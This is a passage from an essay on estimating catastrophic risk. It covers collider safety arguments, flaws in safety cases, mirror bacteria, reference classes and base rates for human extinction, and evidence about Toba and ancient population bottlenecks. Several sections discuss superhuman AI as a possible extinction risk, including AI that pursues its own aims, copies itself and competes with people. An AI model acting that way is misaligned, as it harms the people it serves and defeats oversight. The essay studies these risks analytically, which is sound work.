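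The physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the debris would be almost at rest. Newly forming stars would sweep up any strangelets, and a star that turned into strange matter would look like a supernova. Since supernovae are rare, the physicists put the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime below 2 × 10⁻⁸. This argument also doesn't cover every case, because a strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before it reached a star would do no harm in space but could start to grow at RHIC.

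Jaffe and colleagues concluded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" and relied mainly on theory. By one deliberately generous estimate, a typical dangerous strangelet, if such a thing can exist, would appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) pointed out possible flaws in the limits based on the Moon and stars, but accepted that these flaws don't affect the theoretical arguments.

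### White dwarfs and neutron stars

The main worry about the LHC was that its collisions could make microscopic black holes, which some theories with extra dimensions of space allow. Physicists expect these to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds through a process Stephen Hawking predicted. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what would happen if that prediction were wrong.

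*Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) estimates that in 4 billion years the Earth has received 6 × 10²² cosmic-ray collisions above the LHC's maximum energy, and the Sun 7.1 × 10²⁶. Ten years of the LHC would produce about 10¹⁷. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), such a count would fall by a factor of about 56 if the cosmic rays were iron nuclei instead of protons. The Earth's total would then be about 11,000 times the LHC's, down from 600,000 times.

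But any black holes that cosmic rays made would be moving very fast. If they carried an electric charge, electrical forces would stop the lighter ones inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. Neutral ones would fly straight through. A few neutral black holes made at the LHC, however, might be slower than 11 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity, and would stay.

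Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for something dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. A white dwarf, the remnant of a burnt-out star, has about the mass of the Sun in a volume the size of the Earth. Anything crossing it meets roughly a million times as much matter as it would crossing the Earth.

A suitable white dwarf must be weakly magnetic as well as heavy and old, because a strong magnetic field drains energy from cosmic rays before they land. Giddings and Mangano list eight examples, including WD1236-495, which has 1.1 times the mass of the Sun and is at least a billion years old. They calculate that even if all the cosmic rays were iron nuclei, a pessimistic assumption because iron would produce fewer black holes, a suitable white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.

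The remaining question was how quickly a trapped black hole would grow. In these theories, gravity is unusually strong at very short distances and returns to its ordinary strength beyond a crossover distance. Nobody knows that distance, but a larger one would mean faster growth. Giddings and Mangano found two limits by assuming the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a white dwarf.

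- If the crossover distance is below about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do the Earth any serious harm.
- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

These ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one of them. Growth would be about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth under comparable conditions. In the slowest case that matters, a white dwarf would last about 80 million years, but several known white dwarfs have lasted more than a billion.

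Neutron stars are denser still, but their magnetic fields keep out most of the cosmic rays that matter. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays hit the companion, and any neutral black holes they make can travel on into the neutron star because its magnetic field does not affect them. Over a billion years, the neutron star gets the equivalent of about 2 million years of full exposure. If only a tenth of the cosmic rays are protons, about ten of the heaviest black holes would arrive in that time, and one would be enough to consume the star. This argument is less secure than the one from white dwarfs because it depends more on what cosmic rays are made of, but it provides a separate check.

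The white-dwarf argument is better than the lunar one because it works even if the natural debris is moving fast. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop that debris.

### How small the risk has to be

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that the risk limits for RHIC were less reassuring than they sounded. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk of killing all 6 billion people then alive amounts to 120 expected deaths, and nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill that many. The ceiling of 10⁻⁵ amounts to 60,000 expected deaths.

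Kent used British rules on nuclear waste as a benchmark. They call for further precautions until the yearly risk of killing a handful of people is below one in a million. Applied to everyone on Earth, the same standard requires a yearly risk well below 10⁻¹⁵. Counting future generations lowers the figure to 10⁻²². By either standard, Tegmark and Bostrom's figure of 10⁻¹² is too high to show by itself that the risk is acceptable.

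These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent accepted that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct, but he objected to what the physicists had claimed. An early version of the Brookhaven review said that an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew such remarks and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable.

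Some of the replies Kent considers are reasonable. New physics might lead to discoveries that save lives, and an asteroid 10 kilometres across already hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. But the possible benefits of an experiment can only justify a risk, not make it negligible.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Another problem is that a calculated risk can be so small that nobody could be that sure of having made no mistake in the calculation. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

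Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let *q* be the chance that the safety argument is flawed, *r* the chance of catastrophe if it is sound, and *s* the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. Then

$$\text{total risk} = (1 - q)\,r + q\,s$$

A safety report gives only *r*, the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Then

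$$\text{total risk} = (0.999 \times 10^{-9}) + (10^{-3} \times 10^{-3}) \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so it would hardly change if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰.

One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model, that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also count about 30 steps in the analysis by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error. In their most striking example, they say that RHIC ran for five years on a flawed safety case before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed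 the selection effect, but on Thomas's view that was not a flaw.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. A mistake in a safety argument leaves people with whatever view they would have held without the argument, and isn't itself evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues similarly say that gaps in the cosmic-ray limits would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total chance falls to about two in a billion, only twice the report's figure.

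Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" how likely a disaster at the LHC would be if the safety argument were flawed. They calculate that even if someone would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, this probability would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think a figure that low would need a substantial argument. Physicists who regard stable black holes as close to impossible would say they have one, so the two sides can use the formula to locate their disagreement but not to settle it.

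Using several independent arguments reduces the problem, since all of them would have to fail. Ord and colleagues credit Giddings and Mangano with doing this. If black holes do not evaporate, they may still keep their charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun. If they lose their charge, the evidence from dense stars still applies. But these arguments share some physics. For example, all comparisons between colliders and cosmic rays assume special relativity. Experimenters have tested it well, but if it were wrong, all of these comparisons could fail.

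### When there is no natural counterpart

Scientists who worked on the first atomic bombs had a similar worry, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A bomb heats the air around it, and hot enough nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release more energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough to repeat the process, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. No known natural event had heated a large volume of the Earth's air to such a temperature, so the scientists had no evidence comparable to cosmic rays and had to rely on calculation.

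Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists. The report found that hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion, so any fusion reaction would die out. It still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of disaster had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that would produce such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

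Bethe was probably right, because his conclusion followed from well-established physics rather than a delicate estimate. But calculations about bombs can be wrong. In 1954, designers from the same laboratory predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Nuclear explosions have confirmed that the atmosphere does not ignite, but people had to take the risk to get that evidence.

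Mirror-image bacteria have no natural counterpart either. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known living things build their proteins and DNA from the same set. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that people, animals and plants might have weak defences against such a bacterium, because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to attack it.

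Nobody has made a mirror-image organism, and the group thought it was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence shows it would be safe. Scientists have since held international meetings on which research should be off limits, partly because mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce may be useful in medicine.

Humans have lived with ordinary bacteria throughout their history, but this is poor evidence that they could live with mirror-image bacteria, because their immune systems evolved to detect the ordinary kind. The apparent absence of mirror-image bacteria from nature does not show that they could not thrive. Evolution may never have produced one, because an ordinary bacterium would have to replace nearly all its molecules with their mirror images at once.

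### What has to match

For a natural record to count as evidence about a new technology, the answer to each of these questions should be yes.

1. Does the natural process share the feature that might cause the harm? For colliders this is concentrated energy, and for mirror-image bacteria it is the handedness of their molecules.
2. Would the results behave in the same way afterwards, or can a known difference be allowed for? A difference in speed nearly defeated the argument from the Moon, and white dwarfs solved the problem for black holes.
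3. Has the process happened often enough? Natural events have to outnumber the planned ones by a margin that fits the stakes.
4. Would a past disaster have left a trace that someone could find? Missing white dwarfs would be such a trace, but vacuum decay would leave nobody to look.

Nature has tested many new technologies only in part. Some researchers have proposed cooling the planet by releasing sulphur compounds high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The particles from an eruption fall out of the air after a year or two, so eruptions are good evidence about cooling over that period but much weaker evidence about a programme that continues for decades.

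An engineered virus would resemble natural ones in how it enters cells and copies itself, so the history of disease is some guide to it. But a designer could try to combine traits that rarely or never occur together in nature, and that history provides the least evidence about those combinations.

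## Counting inventions, disasters and species instead

Cosmic rays are a close natural counterpart to particle colliders, but few new technologies have one that close. People who still want to base their risk estimates on a historical record have therefore counted things other than years of survival. Some count inventions that turned out to be safe, some count disasters by the share of humanity they killed, and some count species that died out after a more capable one arrived. These records lead to very different estimates.

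Any single event belongs to many classes, and these classes have different base rates. This is called the reference class problem. A motor insurer's new customer may be under 25, live in a village and have no previous claims. Young drivers might claim more often than average and village drivers less often, and the insurer cannot work out which rate applies by arithmetic alone. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the problem also affect theories that do not define probability as a frequency.

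An insurer with millions of old policies can look up young village drivers with clean records and check which of those details predict claims. Nobody can do that for human extinction, because it has never happened. An AI system more intelligent than people would be an invention, a product, a danger experts had warned about and, on some views, something like a new species.

### A hundred safe inventions

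Scott Alexander gives an example of the first kind of count in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, so the base rate looks like roughly 0 per cent. Laplace's rule of succession gives a slightly higher figure for the next invention:

$$\frac{1}{100+2} \approx 0.98\%$$

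That sounds reassuring, but inventions keep coming. After *n* safe inventions, the same rule puts the chance that at least one of the next *m* is fatal at

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

For the next ten inventions this is 10/111, or about 9 per cent. For the next hundred it is 100/201, or almost exactly half.

As with natural risk, these figures are probably too high, because the rule gives the first invention an even chance of killing everyone. A common alternative prior, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 1, roughly halves them, to 0.5 per cent for the next invention and 4.6 per cent for the next ten. But with either prior, the record alone is weak evidence. If each invention had a 2.3 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a one in ten chance of surviving a hundred of them, and the next ten would carry a 21 per cent risk of extinction.

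The calculation also assumes that every invention has the same unknown chance of killing everyone, but nuclear weapons are plainly more dangerous than spectacles. Suppose that 95 of the hundred inventions could never have killed everyone. Then only the other five are evidence about the risk from dangerous inventions, and the rule gives 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent, for the next invention that could kill everyone. By the same reasoning, a better solar panel belongs with the 95, so its risk is much lower than 1 in 102.

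An estimate based only on dangerous inventions depends on how they are counted. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) considers only inventions that might have seemed threatening beforehand. Using the alternative prior, it puts the chance that the next one causes extinction at 0.6 to 6.3 per cent. The low figure fits a list of about 81 separate inventions, and the high figure fits about seven broad categories. Grouping the same inventions into categories therefore raises the estimate about tenfold.

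Some of the tests are also unfinished. A list made today would count nuclear weapons as a safe invention after 81 years, although thousands still exist.

### Drawing from an urn

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, and Bostrom thinks this is due to luck rather than careful policy.

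His main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough, a few angry people could have destroyed many cities, and no government could have removed all the ingredients.

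The example supports the claim that caution did not save us. It doesn't show that black balls are common, because an urn with none would have produced the same safe draws. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. His definition includes much more than extinction, since it covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He also thinks people might survive a black ball if they had far stronger policing and global government than they do now.

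Suppose that drawing a black ball causes human extinction, and that the urn holds 1,000 balls. People have drawn 100 at random, all safe. Their conclusion should depend on what they believed before the first draw.

| Opinion before any draws | Chance of no black balls, before | Chance of no black balls, after 100 safe draws | Chance that the next ball is black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number of black balls from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
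| An even chance of none, and otherwise every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally probable | 50% | 99% | 0.01% |
| An even chance of none, and otherwise exactly one | 50% | 53% | 0.05% |

The first row, Laplace's rule, leaves a 90 per cent chance of a black ball somewhere in the urn, but only because its starting assumptions made one almost certain. In the second row, the safe draws are strong evidence that the urn has no black balls, since most of the alternatives involved hundreds of them. In the third row, they are almost no evidence, because a single black ball would usually still be among the 900 left. The next draw is probably safe in all three rows, but the chance that the urn contains a black ball differs, and that chance matters more to a civilisation that intends to go on drawing.

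The model also assumes that people draw at random, which Bostrom admits is unrealistic. He suggests that the urn is more like a tube, since some technologies have to come before others. The hundred safe draws then all came from the near end, and they are a poor sample of the far end if later technologies tend to be more powerful. He also imagines balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. Szilard, for example, saw the danger of a chain reaction long before anyone built a bomb. If such clues exist, examining a particular technology is a better way to judge its danger than counting the earlier safe ones.

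### Disasters by the share of people they killed

Counting disasters avoids one weakness of the invention count, because disasters vary in size. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divides each death toll by the world population when the event began. It leaves out genocides because the war tolls already include many of them.

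The search found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity. Seventeen of these killed at least 1 per cent within a decade, and all 17 were wars, famines or epidemics. Eleven of them have happened since 1500, which implies about a 2 per cent chance of such an event each year. Steinhardt calculates the rate from 1500 because older records are less complete.

Larger disasters were rarer. Above 1 per cent, the frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, so the yearly rate of disasters that kill at least a share *r* of humanity is about

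$$\frac{0.0002}{r}$$

Setting *r* to 10 per cent gives 0.2 per cent a year, or one such disaster every five centuries. Steinhardt infers about a 5 per cent chance of one in the next 25 years.

That second rate comes from the fitted curve, since no event after 1500 killed close to 10 per cent of humanity. The full list, in a draft of the essay called *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, gives 3.1 per cent for the Second World War and 2.2 per cent for the influenza of 1918. Only the Black Death, at 27 per cent, and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian, at 15 per cent, killed more than 10 per cent. Two such events in about 2,000 years is half the rate the curve predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance or missing records.

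Setting *r* at 100 per cent in the same formula would give an extinction rate of 1 in 5,000 per year, or 2 per cent per century. Steinhardt does not extend the curve that far. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about 1 in 200 million billion, so the curve cannot describe the whole human past. Survival is weaker evidence about dangers that depend on farming and crowded settlements, because farming began only about 10,000 years ago. The chance of surviving that long at the same rate would have been 14 per cent.

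The curve also fails at its lower end, where it predicts a disaster that kills at least 0.1 per cent of people every five years, but the records contain one about every 12 years. Steinhardt suggests that people may have failed to record smaller disasters, or that a different curve fits better. One such curve, the log-normal, falls faster for the largest disasters and would make extinction much less likely. The data cannot show which curve is right for disasters so much larger than the Black Death. The only recorded event that might have come close to killing everyone is the Toba eruption. Steinhardt lists it with a 97 per cent fall in population, but the evidence for that collapse is disputed.

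Bostrom, by contrast, considers a future technology that would let an average person kill at least a million people. He thinks it may be about equally likely that the limit would be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. On that assumption, one in three of the technologies that could kill at least a hundred million people could kill everyone. If Steinhardt's curve held all the way up, only one in a hundred of the disasters that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity would kill everyone. The figures differ partly because Bostrom is describing what a weapon could do rather than how often people would use it, but mostly because his figure comes from a prior and Steinhardt's from a record of wars, famines and plagues.

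### Whether technology makes base rates meaningless

Steinhardt argues that base rates help to identify which differences between the past and the present matter, in reply to people who reject all such counts because they think the present is too different. People have developed many technologies, and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition, so being new cannot by itself put a technology's risk far above the base rate. The technology would also have to share some property with the things that did cause catastrophes.

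Steinhardt finds that some causes of past disasters, such as changes in climate, were large from the start. Others spread by copying themselves, as diseases and invasive species do, and were most destructive where their victims had no defences. Others were groups of people who coordinated to take land or power. Engineered pathogens also copy themselves, and nuclear weapons make wars worse. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly, and developers might train them to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. Steinhardt guessed that AI would add 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent chance of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

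This is a sensible way to use a base rate, but the claim that no technology has caused a catastrophe is too generous. Steinhardt's own list includes two world wars and the smallpox epidemic that reached Mexico in 1520 after Europeans crossed the Atlantic. He also argues that most catastrophes had several causes. On that view, technology contributed to at least three of the 11, even though ships, railways and artillery did not cause those disasters alone.

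Steinhardt leaves open whether calendar years are the right unit. The world economy doubled about as many times between 1900 and today as between the year 0 and 1900. If danger grows with each doubling, catastrophes should now be much more frequent. He sees no sign of this. His lists have nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half. Better food production probably explains part of the fall, and he thinks American military dominance, which may not last, explains much of the rest.

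### Species displaced by more capable ones

Unlike any record of humanity, a record of other species can include extinctions. At the fossil extinction rate Steinhardt uses, about 4 per cent of species would be expected to disappear in 40,000 years. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread across the world, about a third of mammal species heavier than 10 kilograms died out. According to the tables in Steinhardt's draft, losses ranged from 5 per cent in southern Africa and Arabia to about two-thirds in Australasia. Of animal species weighing over a tonne, 79 per cent disappeared.

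Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, who conclude that humans caused the pattern and that a changing climate made it worse. African animals had evolved alongside humans and developed defences. Most predators cannot hunt a species to extinction, because their own numbers collapse when prey becomes rare. Humans could, because they ate many other things. A species was therefore most at risk from an unfamiliar newcomer that did not depend on it for food.

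Alexander says that human ancestors have given rise to a more intelligent successor species about a dozen times, and that each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. By that count, the base rate for extinction is about 100 per cent, compared with 0 per cent for inventions. If we apply Laplace's rule, the chance of extinction from superhuman AI is 1 in 102 based on the inventions and 13 in 14, or 93 per cent, based on the species.

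Alexander does not rely on either count. He offers the second to show how easily someone can answer one base rate with another, which writers on the forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis". He argues that anyone who prefers one base rate has to explain why. His own estimate at the time was 33 per cent.

The count of successors has serious problems. A species can disappear without being killed off, by gradually turning into another, and some of the dozen may have ended that way. Nearly every species that lived millions of years ago is extinct, whether or not something cleverer replaced it, so the predecessors' disappearance is weak evidence that their successors killed them. The Neanderthals, whom our lineage probably helped to drive extinct, are a better example, because they met *Homo sapiens* as a separate population. But chimpanzees and gorillas also met a more intelligent relative,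 and they are still alive, though endangered.

### How far apart the classes are

Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. The table gives the chance of human extinction within 50 years of superhuman AGI's arrival, based on the five classes relevant to extinction.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
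|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Combining the classes in different ways gives a prior probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. An ordinary weighted mean of all the classes is about 4 per cent, while a geometric mean, which gives very small estimates more influence, is about 0.03 per cent.

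The top row shows how much the result can depend on the choice of class. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after humans reached them. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the others caused. The average falls to 6 per cent across all great apes, and to 0.1 per cent across all 450 or so species of primate. So the estimate depends on whether the arrival of AGI would be more like that of humans or that of a typical primate, and we cannot learn which from fossils.

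The megafauna died out over thousands of years, and Freitas-Groff converts this into a 50-year risk by assuming that AGI would act much faster than humans did. Humans are also far more numerous and widespread than the lost animals were.

The other classes also have weaknesses. A recalled car part is a defect, but it is weak evidence about whether a new technology will kill everyone. The bottom row includes asteroids and exploding stars, which do not plan or respond to defences. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class and the second most to the bottom row, and calls the whole exercise rough.

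He answers the charge of reference class tennis by saying that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a high or low estimate requires. An estimate above 10 per cent, for instance, relies heavily on what humans did to other animals. The list is useful for that reason, although people can still disagree about which classes to use.

### Choosing a class

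The main requirement for a good reference class, as for a natural record, is that its members share whatever would cause the harm. A list of pathogens that reached populations with no immunity is therefore a better guide to an engineered virus than a list of inventions that includes the printing press. It also helps if some members of the class died out and others survived, because researchers can then compare them to find what made the difference. They can do this with the megafauna record, since losses were much lower in Africa than in Australasia, but not with the hundred inventions, which all had the same outcome.

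A good estimate should also stay about the same under different reasonable definitions of the class. Grouping 81 inventions into seven categories multiplies the estimated risk by ten, and replacing great apes with all primates divides it by more than fifty. An estimate that changes this much mostly reflects how someone chose to define the class.

All of these tests depend on a prior judgement about how the technology works. People who group advanced AI with inventions have to assume that it would stay under its users' control, as tools generally do, while those who group it with new species have to assume that it would pursue its own aims and compete with people for resources. An insurer can check a similar assumption about drivers against next year's claims. There are no comparable records for human extinction, so support for either choice has to come from evidence about the AI systems themselves.

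## How hard it would be to kill everyone

A base rate for inventions or species combines how often a danger arises with how deadly it is. Researchers can also study lethality alone by asking what a catastrophe would have to do to kill everyone. The answer depends on where people live and what they need to survive, so researchers can study it without having past human extinctions to count.

By ÓhÉigeartaigh's standard, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every kind of place where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the danger and respond to it in time. But the catastrophe would not have to kill everyone directly. If the last few hundred people could not raise a new generation, the species would end when they died.

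### What protects eight billion people

The simplest protection against extinction is the number of people. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 80 million, slightly fewer than now live in Germany. A death rate of 99.9 per cent would leave 8 million, and each further nine would again divide the number of survivors by ten.

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
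| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. By that standard, a disaster would have to kill roughly 999,999 people in every million. A population of 5,000 that grew by 1 per cent a year would reach 8 billion in about 1,400 years. At 0.1 per cent a year it would take about 14,000 years, which is still short compared with the 200,000 years humans have existed. Recovery would also depend on where the survivors lived. Five thousand people scattered in pairs across six continents probably could not find partners and share skills as they could in one fertile valley.

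Distance between groups helps because a disaster has to succeed separately in each place. Suppose that 100 communities have no contact with one another, and that a disaster has a 95 per cent chance of wiping out any one of them. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 100 die is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6 per cent. The result depends heavily on independence. If there is a 10 per cent chance that all the communities share some fatal weakness, the chance that everyone dies rises to about 10.5 per cent, and another thousand communities would hardly lower it.

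People who live in different climates and eat different foods are less likely to share the same weaknesses. A cold summer that ruins wheat in Canada may spare crops in Kenya, and people on a coast can fish when their fields fail. If the world's food stores could feed everyone for one month, they could feed 1 per cent of people for more than eight years, provided the food kept and the survivors could get to it.

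Modern life removes some of this protection. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Martin Rees's point that a break in power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable. Baum, whom the review also cites, warns that estimates based on the long survival of the genus *Homo* ignore how old hazards would interact with such weaknesses. The warning is fair, but these weaknesses would probably affect how many people died more than whether anyone survived. People who farm, herd or fish for themselves would lose the least if distant supplies stopped.

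### Why the last survivors differ from everyone else

The survivors of a disaster tend to be the people who lived further from it, had better shelter or, in an epidemic, could resist the infection. Suppose that one person in a thousand lives in a sheltered place, and that a disaster kills half the people in those places and everyone elsewhere. The overall death rate is 99.95 per cent, yet 4 million of the world's 8 billion people survive. If the same disaster killed half the survivors each time it struck, it would have to strike 11 more times to reduce them to about 2,000.

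So a cause that can kill 99 per cent of people may be far from able to kill the rest. This is another reason not to extend Steinhardt's curve of past disasters to 100 per cent.

Survivors of one catastrophe can also be more vulnerable to the next. They may have lost their doctors, their tools and a year's harvest, so a second disaster that they would once have survived could kill them. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world recovering from nuclear war that no longer has the resources to divert an asteroid. Several past mass extinctions were probably so severe because different stresses reinforced each other. Still, ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total human extinction "a very high bar", even for several of these threats combined.

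### What the Toba eruption did

The Toba volcano erupted about 74,000 years ago and ejected the equivalent of 2,800 to 5,300 cubic kilometres of solid rock in 9 to 14 days, roughly a thousand times as much as Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did in 1991. According to a theory from 1998, the eruption caused a six-year volcanic winter and nearly wiped out humanity. In *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen*, the anthropologist John Hawks endorses a 2018 paper in which Chad Yost and colleagues consider the theory falsified.

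Newer evidence comes from the bed of Lake Chala in eastern Africa, where mud has settled in yearly pairs of dark and light layers. The light layers consist mostly of algae that bloom in the cool, dry season, when wind and cooling stir the water. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (Park, Lane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 0.3-millimetre band of Toba's volcanic glass in this mud. For about 260 years before the eruption, light layers were faint or absent. The first light layer after the eruption was 1.2 millimetres thick, which suggests an unusually cool and dry season, and the next rainy season left only a thin dark layer. By the third year the lake was returning to normal.

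Park and colleagues conclude that the Toba eruption caused modest cooling in the region and a drought of less than two years, a smaller disturbance than other natural changes in climate. The evidence from the lake covers only one part of Africa, but the theory that humans nearly went extinct was largely about people who lived there.

People much closer to the volcano also seem to have survived. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris et al., 2020) found that people at Dhaba in India, less than a kilometre from thick deposits of Toba ash, made stone tools the same way before and after the eruption, and that the technique changed only about 48,000 years ago. There are no human fossils from India for this period, so archaeologists have to infer who made the tools. The team found 719 stone artefacts in the layers from before the eruption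 and 132 in those from after it. The difference may reflect how quickly soil built up or how much of each layer the team dug, but it means that the unchanged technique isn't evidence of an unchanged population.

Smithsonian Magazine describes another site, in Ethiopia, where people ate more fish during dry periods that seem to be linked to the eruption. Michael Petraglia, who worked on the Indian site but not the Ethiopian one, told The Spokesman-Review that the finds contradict the idea that a volcanic winter almost drove humans to extinction.

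South-east Arabia may have fared worse. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* reports a gap in human occupation between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different tools before and after, and suggests that Toba could have caused a local extinction. A gap of 20,000 years could have many other causes. But if Toba was the cause, the gap illustrates how dispersal protects a species, since people died out in one region while others survived elsewhere.

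The milder the effects of the Toba eruption were, the less they tested human resilience, so human survival of Toba is weak evidence that people could survive several years without a summer.

### A claimed collapse 900,000 years ago

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported a far narrower escape. Using the genomes of 3,154 living people, they calculated that human ancestors numbered about 1,280 breeding individuals from around 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. According to Science News' *Extreme cold may have nearly wiped out human ancestors 900,000 years ago*, they estimated the earlier breeding population at 58,600 to 135,000, which would mean a fall of 98 to 99 per cent.

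The FitCoal method starts by counting how many genetic variants appear in one copy of the genome in a sample, how many appear in two, and so on. Past population size affects these counts, so a computer can search for the population history that best explains them. But different histories can produce almost identical counts.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) argue in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya* that this is what went wrong. They noticed that Hu and colleagues had found the collapse in African populations but not in others. People outside Africa separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so both groups had the same ancestors 900,000 years ago. A collapse at that time should have left traces in both.

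Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, built an imaginary population history with a gentle decline that gives almost the same counts of genetic variants as the severe collapse. When they gave FitCoal the exact counts for the gentle history, it still produced a severe collapse. Two other methods roughly recovered the gentle decline from simulated genomes. Cousins and Durvasula also found that a model with the collapse fits the real data worse than one without it.

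The original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested FitCoal against ten billion simulations and found it much more accurate than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues used to construct their milder population history. FitCoal also detected a collapse in simulated data that contained one, while mushi missed it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) adds that the team no longer finds a significant difference between African and other populations.

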